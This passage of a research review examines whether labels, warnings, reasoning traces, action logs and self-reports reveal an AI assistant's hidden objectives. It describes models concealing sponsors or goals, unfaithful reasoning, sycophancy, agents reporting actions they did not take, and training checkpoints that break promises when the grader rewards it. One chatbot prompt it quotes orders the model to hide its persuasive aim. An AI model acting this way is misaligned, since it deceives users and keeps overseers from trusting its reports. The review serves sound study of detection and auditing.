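Detection was also a poor guide to resistance for particular tactics. In the Watchdog experiment, people most often flagged messages in which the assistant pretended to have human feelings or memories, but they still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged only 4.0% of messages containing flattery and followed 77.0% of the accompanying suggestions. People who were better at identifying misinformation flagged more messages but were no less likely to comply. These findings were exploratory, and the suggestions differed in more than the tactics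 that accompanied them.

Even DISARM users rarely challenged the assistant's motives. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that these users sent and found no resistance in 40.5%. Users argued with the content of the advice in 28.4% of messages and confronted the assistant about its intentions or manipulation in 4.6%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, but this doesn't prove that resisting protected the others, who may have disagreed more strongly from the start.

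Users can also object for purely practical reasons. Someone who asks a financial assistant for specific funds and fees may avoid a bad investment without naming the assistant's objective.

Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve. They collected the answers for exploratory analysis and don't report in their main results how many people correctly identified the hidden incentive. Many DISARM users could also have read the answer on the screen. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about resistance than about people's ability to infer a hidden objective.

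### Why the results differ

A disclosure may work better if it explains how the objective affects the advice. A label alone may not be enough, even for a perfectly logical reader.

Suppose a chatbot shows someone five books, each with a 50% chance of suiting them. The chatbot praises the sponsored book and expresses doubts about the other four. The reader knows that an honest assistant would express doubts about 20% of books that suit a reader and 80% of those that don't. If the reader trusts the chatbot's doubts about a book, the chance that it suits them becomes:

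(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

After seeing a "Sponsored" label, the reader sensibly ignores the praise and still gives the sponsored book a 50% chance. That book still looks like the best choice because the reader believes the chatbot's doubts about the other four. If a disclosure explained that the chatbot criticizes every unsponsored book, the reader could ignore those doubts too and would again give all five books a 50% chance.

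DISARM linked a particular phrase to a tactic and an incentive. The shop's labels identified what the chatbot was promoting. AI Watchdog identified a suspected tactic but not whom the tactic served. The more specific disclosures were more effective, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and measures, so specificity may not be the reason.

Timing could also matter. AI Watchdog responded to particular messages, so a user could reconsider a suggestion before acting on it. DISARM's tags also appeared during the conversation. Yet the bookshop's labels had little effect, even though they were visible when people made their choices. A well-timed disclosure may still fail if it leaves out how the advice is biased.

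The end of the DISARM experiment provides some evidence about late disclosure. The researchers told all participants about the manipulation and the assistant's hidden incentive. Participants who had used the ordinary chat window then rated the advice as more biased, with the average rising from 4.30 to 5.28. Their intention to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63, still above the 3.23 that DISARM users had reported before this explanation. Earlier disclosure may therefore protect users better, but the two groups had received different amounts of information by then. The researchers didn't measure the target belief again after the explanation.

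People also had more reason to resist in some experiments than in others. A randomly sponsored novel could be an excellent choice, whereas the favoured hotel was a worse deal and DISARM's assistant promoted harmful beliefs. A disclosure should have a larger effect when it reveals that an assistant's objective conflicts with the user's than when it reveals only that someone has paid to promote a product the user may like.

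### Human advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Research on human advisers gives another reason to expect mixed results from disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was higher. When these advisers disclosed their incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

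Advisers may have exaggerated because they felt freer to do so after giving a warning, or because they expected listeners to discount what they said. The labelled chatbot in the bookshop showed little sign of doing the same, as it used much the same tactics as the unlabelled one. But the researchers had told both versions to persuade as strongly as possible, which left little room for disclosure to make the chatbot pushier. A company that must label its advertisements could still respond by making them more persuasive.

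In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advisers less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow their advice. Refusing it could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

These findings suggest that the source of a disclosure could affect how people respond to it. The warnings from AI Watchdog and DISARM came from outside the assistant, so users could reject the assistant's advice without responding to a confession from it. Many people probably worry less about offending a chatbot than about offending a financial adviser. They might feel more pressure if the chatbot acts like a friend and appears disappointed when they refuse its advice.

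Smith and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that disclosure can backfire. This was one reason they designed DISARM to explain how the tactics work as well as identify them. But the experiment didn't test a version without the explanations, so it's unknown how much they contributed.

### Telling people an AI's motive in advance

Descriptions of an AI system's motives can also change how people judge it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness, empathy and effectiveness*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told participants that a mental-health chatbot had caring, manipulative or no motives. People who thought it had caring motives found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

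If people's impressions of a system depend partly on what they have heard about it, a reassuring goal disclosure could make them trust it too much, and a false accusation too little. Researchers who test only true warnings about manipulative assistants can't tell whether people used the warning to examine the evidence or simply believed it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure with a chatbot designed to be as persuasive as possible. The 1,500 British participants discussed issues on which chatbots had previously changed people's opinions substantially. One group received no disclosure, and another saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The study also found that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion.

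The experiment took place in July 2026, the week before Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to require that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. This information doesn't reveal the system's objective, since an AI assistant can be helpful, sycophantic or secretly working for a sponsor. Telling users that an assistant is trying to persuade them is more useful, but they also need to know what it is steering them to believe or do and who benefits.

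The positive result also suggests that disclosure can sometimes reduce persuasion without DISARM's detailed commentary. People may find it easier to resist an argument about a public issue after learning that the chatbot intends to persuade them than to choose among unfamiliar books after learning which are sponsored. In the bookshop, people still had to choose a book, and the chatbot was their main source of information.

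### An experiment that would isolate the effect of naming the goal

DISARM disclosed tactics and incentives together, so its benefit can't be divided between them. A simple model makes the problem clear. Let T be 1 if users see the assistant's tactics and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 if they see its goal and 0 otherwise. The average change in belief towards the assistant's goal is then:

change = a + bT + cG + dTG

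Here a is the change without disclosure, b is the effect of showing only the tactics, c is the effect of showing only the goal, and d is any additional effect of showing both. DISARM compared a group that saw both with a group that saw neither, so its 12-point reduction is an estimate of b + c + d. The reduction could have come entirely from showing the tactics, entirely from showing the goal, or from the additional effect of showing them together.

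To separate these effects, researchers would need four groups: one with no disclosure, one that sees only the tactics, one that sees only the goal, and one that sees both. The goal disclosure should be specific, such as "This assistant is trying to make you depend on it." All the disclosures would need to appear at the same time and come from the same source. The assistant should also respond to resistance the same way in every group, or users in one group might face less pressure.

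The researchers should repeat all four conditions with an honest assistant, where any accusation of manipulation would be false. The selective benefit of a disclosure would then be:

fall in acceptance of harmful advice − fall in acceptance of good advice

Researchers could test whether participants understand the assistant's goal by asking them to predict how it would answer a new question, or to identify which parts of a new answer serve that goal. Asking them to name the goal wouldn't be enough, because those who had already seen it might only be remembering what they read. After the test, participants could make a decision with real consequences, so that researchers could measure separately whether they detect the assistant's influence and whether they resist it.

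Individual changes in belief in the DISARM study had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 250 people in each of its eight groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference between showing only the tactics and showing both the tactics and the goal. The total of 2,000 people is practical, since about as many took part in the bookshop experiment.

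## Explanations that AI systems write about themselves

Most explanations in a chat window come from the assistant itself, unlike the warnings from DISARM and AI Watchdog. The assistant may give reasons for a recommendation or show its reasoning step by step. If it acts for the user, it may also show a plan and a log of its actions. Such text can expose a wrong objective only if it accurately describes what produced the behaviour and lets the reader see that something is wrong.

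### Reasons for an answer

Research on the reasons AI systems give for their answers mostly measures overreliance, the share of wrong answers that people accept. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, even when humans had written the explanations. It then reports five experiments with 731 people that tested when explanations help.

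Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance (accepting wrong suggestions) in the largest ones, where following a coloured line is much easier than solving the maze. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right, up") did not reduce overreliance in mazes of any size. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

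Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this idea, a user checks an explanation if

c < p × q × L

where c is the cost of checking, p is the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is bad, q is the chance that a check would reveal the problem, and L is the loss it would prevent. Suppose a bad hotel recommendation would cost a traveller 60 euros, and a check takes two euros' worth of time and reveals a bad recommendation half the time. A traveller who sees a 10% chance of bad advice should check, because the expected saving is three euros. If the traveller puts the chance at 2%, the expected saving is only 60 cents.

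The maze experiments kept both p and q high. Participants learned during training that the AI made one mistake in five, and anyone who followed the line could see it cross a wall. Someone using a sponsored assistant may have no reason to expect bad advice. The assistant's reasons for recommending a hotel, such as a central location and a roof terrace, may also be true. Checking them would take time without revealing that the assistant had left out a cheaper hotel next door.

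*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when an AI system argues for a false conclusion. The experiment was first described in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). In it, 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only verdicts, and others also saw a reason for each.

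A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and giving a reason for it added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a reason lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers had not registered that comparison in advance, and the difference may be partly because people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, which would have left honest explanations less room to change them.

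People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation. People believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the stated reason did not support the verdict. The trivia items are weaker evidence than the headlines, since an example in the paper treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, although flight recorders are orange.

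None of these explanations was faithful, including the honest ones. The researchers gave GPT-3, an early language model, a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and the model completed the sentence. It therefore produced reasons for a verdict the researchers had already chosen. An assistant with hidden instructions to recommend one hotel produces its reasons in much the same way. The researchers measured how such reasons affect beliefs, but did not ask participants what they thought the AI system was trying to do.

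### Language-model accounts of other agents

A language model can also describe what another AI system is doing. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they found them. Others searched every room first, and a few ignored both and followed a fixed route.

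GPT-4 explained single moves, and the researchers checked whether each explanation identified the agent's strategy. The most revealing cases were moves that an agent might make under either of the first two strategies. Each figure below comes from 20 such cases.

| What GPT-4 received besides the current scene | Agent that rescues at once | Agent that searches first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent's behaviour | 70% correct | 0% correct |
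| Samples of the agent's behaviour | 60% correct | 0% correct |
| Rules approximating the agent's decision | 90% correct | 90% correct |

The rules came from a decision tree, a simple program trained to imitate the agent. Without these rules, GPT-4 assumed that an agent in a disaster would start rescuing people. Human participants often made the same assumption. Many people in the Ms. Pacman experiment similarly assumed that the agent wanted to survive. An explanation that assumes the expected goal will sound right to users, but it will be wrong whenever the agent is pursuing a different one.

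Forty people also made 1,106 judgements about which of two explanations was more helpful. Half of the explanations based on samples of behaviour contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning. Participants' preferences did not differ significantly between these and the accurate ones, so they either did not notice the errors or did not mind them.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with rule-based explanations as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on samples of behaviour. These figures suggest that people predicted worse with the sample-based explanations than with no explanation. Yet participants did not significantly prefer the rule-based explanations. In interviews, some said that an explanation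 did not match the agent's strategy but could have been valid for a different agent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect invented content, because they found no significant relationship between the explanations participants marked as faulty and the ones that were faulty. This evidence is weak. The odds ratio was 1.6, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.3 to 10, so participants could have been quite good at finding invented content or worse than chance.

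Follow-up questions may help users detect a wrong objective. In an example from *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a user asked why the medic agent had ignored a victim in a particular room. The language model suggested, as one possibility, that saving the victim had not been part of the agent's decision. The user's contrastive question drew out priorities that the original explanation had only implied. In two studies, with five and ten participants, people found such conversations helpful mainly when the agent did something they had not expected. However, the model had access to the agent's decision rules, and without them its answers would have been guesses.

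### Displayed reasoning

Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it could be a better guide to what produced the answer than reasons written afterwards.

Researchers test this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning says that the hint influenced it:

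acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across all the models, the rate for hints that appealed to sycophancy was 53.9%.

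That last figure is uncertain because it depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young cites a comparison of three automatic methods for classifying the same 10,276 switched answers. The overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between methods, and for sycophancy hints, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so a product that shows users only the answer hides most of these acknowledgements. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most reasoning of any kind.

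Even a low rate of acknowledgement could help someone who reads many answers, since one acknowledgement may be enough to raise suspicion. If a sponsor influences ten answers and each has an independent 25% chance of acknowledging it, the chance of at least one acknowledgement is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At a rate of 2%, the chance is only 18%, and Chen, Benton and colleagues found a rate below 2% when training had rewarded models for exploiting hints. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because training that makes a model conceal a sponsor once may make it do so every time.

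Acknowledging a hint is also less informative than stating an objective. "The user seems to prefer B" is only a feature explanation. A model could write it whether it was trying to please the user or treating the user's opinion as evidence of the right answer. To tell which, a reader would need to know whether the model would still give weight to an opinion it had good reason to think was wrong.

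A model can also show users reasoning that has little effect on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared a model's responses to 100 questions with and without a suggested answer. The model switched to the suggested answer on 58 questions, had already given that answer on 37, and resisted it on five. Far fewer reasoning steps affected the final answer when the suggestion was present, even when the model would have given the same answer without it.

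The model switched to the suggested answer in 58 cases, already gave that answer without the suggestion in 37, and kept a different answer in five. With the suggestion present, far fewer reasoning steps affected the final answer, even when the model would have given that answer anyway. A user could therefore read a full page of reasoning that had little effect on the answer.

### Reasoning that reduces sycophancy and hides the rest

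Asking a model to reason can improve its behaviour even if the reasoning it writes is a poor explanation. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 3,000 questions with correct answers and about as many on matters of opinion. In some prompts, the user or a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The table shows how often models that had originally answered correctly switched to a wrong answer the professor suggested.

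| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six are old by late 2026, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the percentages.

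When the model was still sycophantic after reasoning, this was often hard to see in the text. On questions with correct answers, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly ended with the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that favoured the suggestion. On matters of opinion, it usually gave only the advantages of the favoured option. The length, vocabulary, sentence structure and emotional tone of the reasoning hardly changed, so a reader could not have relied on style to detect the sycophancy.

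A careful reader might notice an abrupt change of answer, but a one-sided argument is harder to recognize if the reader doesn't know what it leaves out. For example, someone who asks whether to leave a job and gets six good reasons to leave may not think of the reasons to stay. Feng and colleagues did not test whether people notice either pattern.

Even when the reasoning corrected the sycophancy, it usually didn't mention the professor's or user's opinion. The omission therefore doesn't show whether the model resisted the opinion or gave in to it.

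### Plans and action logs

Agents that browse and buy things for users often show a plan before they start and a trace of their actions as they work. Part of a trace may be a direct record, such as a screenshot or a list of clicks. The rest is the agent's own description of what it did, which can be wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who ordered a pizza and two side dishes using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, although the cart contained only two.

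This happened in the first of three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In another task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

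The second study compared three ways to summarize finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the output was wrong | Judged correctly when the output was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% |
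| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the differences. Participants' comments suggest that attention to the agent's process was another cause. People who accepted a wrong output often said that the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to it. A competent agent's process would also look reasonable if the agent had the wrong objective.

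For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs with either display, and that the small gain came from accepting two more correct outputs. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong output, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary trace.

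The new display may have raised confidence because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false. A sponsored hotel-booking agent could also get every tick with truthful reports, by finding a room in Paris for the right dates and under 200 euros, and still choose the sponsor's hotel over a better one that met the same requirements.

Previewing the plan has a similar limitation. "Search for hotels, compare them and book the best one" describes both an honest agent and a sponsored one, because the plan doesn't define "best". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many assumptions arise only once the agent is working, as the estimated youth price did. They cite He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust agents appropriately.

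Previews of individual actions may help users catch more errors. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant who had not enabled them didn't notice that the agent had put four croissants in the cart. But participants struggled to follow the web page and the agent's messages at the same time, and most relied mainly on the agent's stated reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers who use agents at work described checking what the agents did by sampling parts of it and using rules of thumb, rather than reading everything.

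Better displays can make technical failures easy to find. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a tool called VibeTrace that draws an agent's work as a branching diagram and marks errors in red. One user clicked three red marks and discovered that the agent had failed to produce a web page because it lacked permission to save its files. These marks don't reveal a wrong objective, because every step can succeed while the agent pursues it.

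The errors in these agent studies were mistakes or technical failures, and none of the reported detection rates comes from an agent with a planted wrong objective. The 54% hit rate in the third study probably overstates how often users would detect a hidden objective, because participants knew they were supposed to look for errors and the errors left evidence, such as a missing price or an unmet requirement.

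A fairer test would give some shopping agents hidden instructions to favour one seller, give others no such instructions, and ensure that every purchase met the user's stated requirements. Participants would see the same kind of log for both and say, without a list of possible answers, what they thought the agent was trying to achieve. Some could also see the products the agent had rejected, with their prices and ratings. Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for something similar, because they could check only the path the agent had taken. If the agent wrote the list of rejected products itself, it could omit the one that would reveal that it favoured a seller. Software that recorded every product on the pages the agent opened would prevent that, but would still miss products on sites the agent never visited.

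## Whether AI systems report their own objectives accurately

A user could read the provider's description of an assistant's goal or ask the assistant directly, instead of studying its log. Suppose a travel company says its assistant aims to find the best hotel for each customer, and the assistant says the same. The company could be lying and actually tuning the assistant to fill a sponsor's rooms. It could also be sincere but wrong, if it rewarded good recommendations during training and the assistant learned to do whatever earned a high score. The assistant's answer could be false because it lacks accurate information about what drives its choices, or because its training or instructions make it withhold that information.

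An internal memo might expose a company that lies about its goal. It wouldn't reveal an objective that nobody at the company knew about.

### Goals that a provider hides

An operator can tell an AI system to hide its goal in a single sentence of its instructions. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had instructions to persuade people of a particular opinion, followed by "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." One of the study's disclosures quoted the start of these instructions. Since the instructions already stated the goal accurately, the operator only had to decide whether to show that statement to users.

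Qiu and Mei found that Meta's official pages do not disclose paid placement or advertiser ranking within Meta AI's answers. They also know of no publicly documented product with an open auction for sponsored content inside the text of an answer. Neither finding shows that a company is hiding anything, because such disclosures would also be missing if a product had no paid placement.

### Goals that training produces by accident

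In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what they want behaves like one that only seeks high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

They used a language model to generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about an imaginary world. In one version of this world, the grader rewards comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer loops. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed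 a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is:

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R ÷ (1 − R))

R₁ is the share of solutions that use comprehensions when the model believes the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the share that use comprehensions when it believes the grader prefers loops. A positive gap (R₁ − R₂) means the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

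The method needs two parties with opposite preferences, but the documents in early trials described only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and started using comprehensions, which made it look as if it were obeying the EU.

Højmark and colleagues then tested the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the original model already favoured the grader. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for judging one version alone.

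The comparison used four checkpoints, versions saved at successive stages of training, from a capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties.

The same thing happened in a task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep that promise or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with gaps calculated from the percentages.

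| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint looked honest as long as it predicted that honesty would score well. If OpenAI had described its goal as an honest assistant, the description could have been sincere and consistent with what testers saw. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was weaker or uncertain in two of the four main sets of coding tests. The checkpoints also lacked safety training, so these percentages don't describe the product people used.

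In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, a model reasoned that it should choose users because graders would reward that choice. Asking such a model about its goal might not help, because it could answer "I serve users" whether its goal was to serve users or to please graders.

### Asking a model to describe itself

Some models can describe their own behaviour without having been told about it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." This statement accurately describes the model's behaviour but does not identify its objective, since a model might write insecure code to harm its users or because it has learned bad habits.

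Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the effect (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and corrected versions did. The harmful versions may have had some knowledge of their own behaviour, but a model that gives toxic answers on many subjects might also do so when asked about itself.

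A stricter test is whether a model's account of itself predicts its behaviour better than a general account of AI would. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran this test on nine sets of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

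The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the same questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

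Models, including the largest commercial ones, did no better when the question was about themselves. Asking about "you" had only one consistent effect, which was that for harmful behaviours, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. An assistant that says it would never favour a sponsor may be giving a flattering description of AI assistants in general.

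This result is compatible with that of Vaugrante and colleagues. A model could correctly report that training has made it more harmful overall without being able to predict which situations bring out the harm. Users usually need to know which situations these are, because few wrong objectives affect every answer.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to admit what it has done. In *Spilling the Beans*, researchers took 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 to answer some of them wrongly and then say truthfully whether its answer had been correct. The training examples contained no hidden objectives.

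The model then received longer tasks with a secret objective in its instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights or getting a student to reveal an email address. The instructions told it to keep the objective confidential. Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, but the retrained model almost always admitted it and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

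A model trained to admit factual errors also admitted to objectives quite unlike anything in its training data. This depended on the model having produced the errors itself. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained only the admissions, they got no details about its objective from follow-up questions. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. When the model was trained to call its answers false on hard questions it consistently got wrong, the training mostly failed to carry over, since the model had no reason to think those answers were false.

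The retrained model also became less obedient. When a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions, it followed the operator 61% of the time, down from 72%. Ordinary disobedience may therefore explain some of its confessions, although the researchers doubt that it was the main cause.

This test resembles the situation of a sponsored assistant, because the sponsor's wishes would often be in the instructions too. The assistant could report those wishes just by repeating its instructions. But the company that wrote the instructions would also decide whether to train the assistant to reveal them.

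*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write a confession after each main answer and rewarded honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task. The separation matters because a model penalised for admitting a shortcut would learn to hide it. Dietz and colleagues report that the method missed little misbehaviour. However, a confession about one answer is narrower than a statement of the objective behind many answers.

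### An objective planted for a blind audit

AI systems have a harder time reporting an objective that they learned in training and that no instruction mentions. For example, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The biases were fictional, so nobody could recognize them from general knowledge. One was a preference for answers that mention a country's population in parentheses.

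*AuditBench* reports that four teams of investigators then examined the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted, and three of them found it. The teams could use methods that a chat window doesn't allow. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

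Dietz and colleagues have since tried to get an open replica, built on Llama 3.3 70B, to report when it exploits a bias. They added an "honest persona", a small set of extra weights that they switch on only after the model has answered, so it can't change the answer. The persona checks the answer for a specified type of problem and passes or fails it. Without the persona, the replica never reported exploiting a bias. With it, the replica flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and wrongly flagged 4.7% of those that didn't. A version with no training on reward exploitation or related topics did about as well.

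Ordinary Llama flagged 46.1% of the same bad answers, so many of them looked suspicious even without inside knowledge. It also had no practice writing such reviews, which may explain part of the gap between it and the trained model. The content of the trained model's reviews is better evidence of inside knowledge. In one, the model wrote that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically", which a reader could hardly have guessed from the answer.

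In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained an adapter, one set of extra weights that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. With the adapter attached, the replica described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours in answer to 100 general questions, compared with 2 without it. But its answers never mentioned that it was trying to maximize the reward model's score, the objective that connected all 52.

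Dietz and colleagues probably got more revealing answers because they showed the persona one response at a time and told it what kind of problem to look for. A user who asked the adapted model in general terms would have received a list of odd habits, such as mentioning populations, and had to work out their common purpose.

Adapters can also memorize the models used to train them. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) reduced this problem by averaging the weights of pairs of trained models. This creates new models that combine the behaviours of each pair without further training. On AuditBench, it raised the rate of correct self-descriptions by 4.7 percentage points.

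### False confessions and sincere denials

A model's admission that it has a hidden objective is useful evidence only if models without that objective rarely make the same admission. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, took 14 models trained to hide a behaviour and trained a copy of the original Llama to imitate each one's answers to everyday requests. When asked directly about their goals, the 14 models admitted the behaviour 22% of the time on average. The imitators admitted it 65% of the time, counting the best checkpoint for each, apparently because they learned the behaviour more readily than they learned to hide it.

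The researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had no hidden objective. The rate of false admissions was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviours, but reached 16.5% for each of the other two, self-promotion and trying to make users emotionally attached. When pressed to name a goal, this model often made up one about maximizing engagement or promoting its developer. It did so even before the extra training, when 9% of its answers counted as admissions of seeking attachment.

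Engagement is also the objective many users would suspect. The imitator of the model that did seek attachment reported that objective 100% of the time. If one assistant in ten had this objective and the others falsely reported it 16.5% of the time, only about 40% of these reports would be true. If a user presses a chatbot until it admits to maximizing engagement, the admission is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

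Other methods have the same weakness. The adapter made by Shenoy and colleagues tends to report behaviours from its own training examples. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did underperform deliberately, and in 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* also tried adjusting models' internal activity to make them more honest. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and an AI investigator that used this tool found the real behaviour in 22.3% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for one without it.

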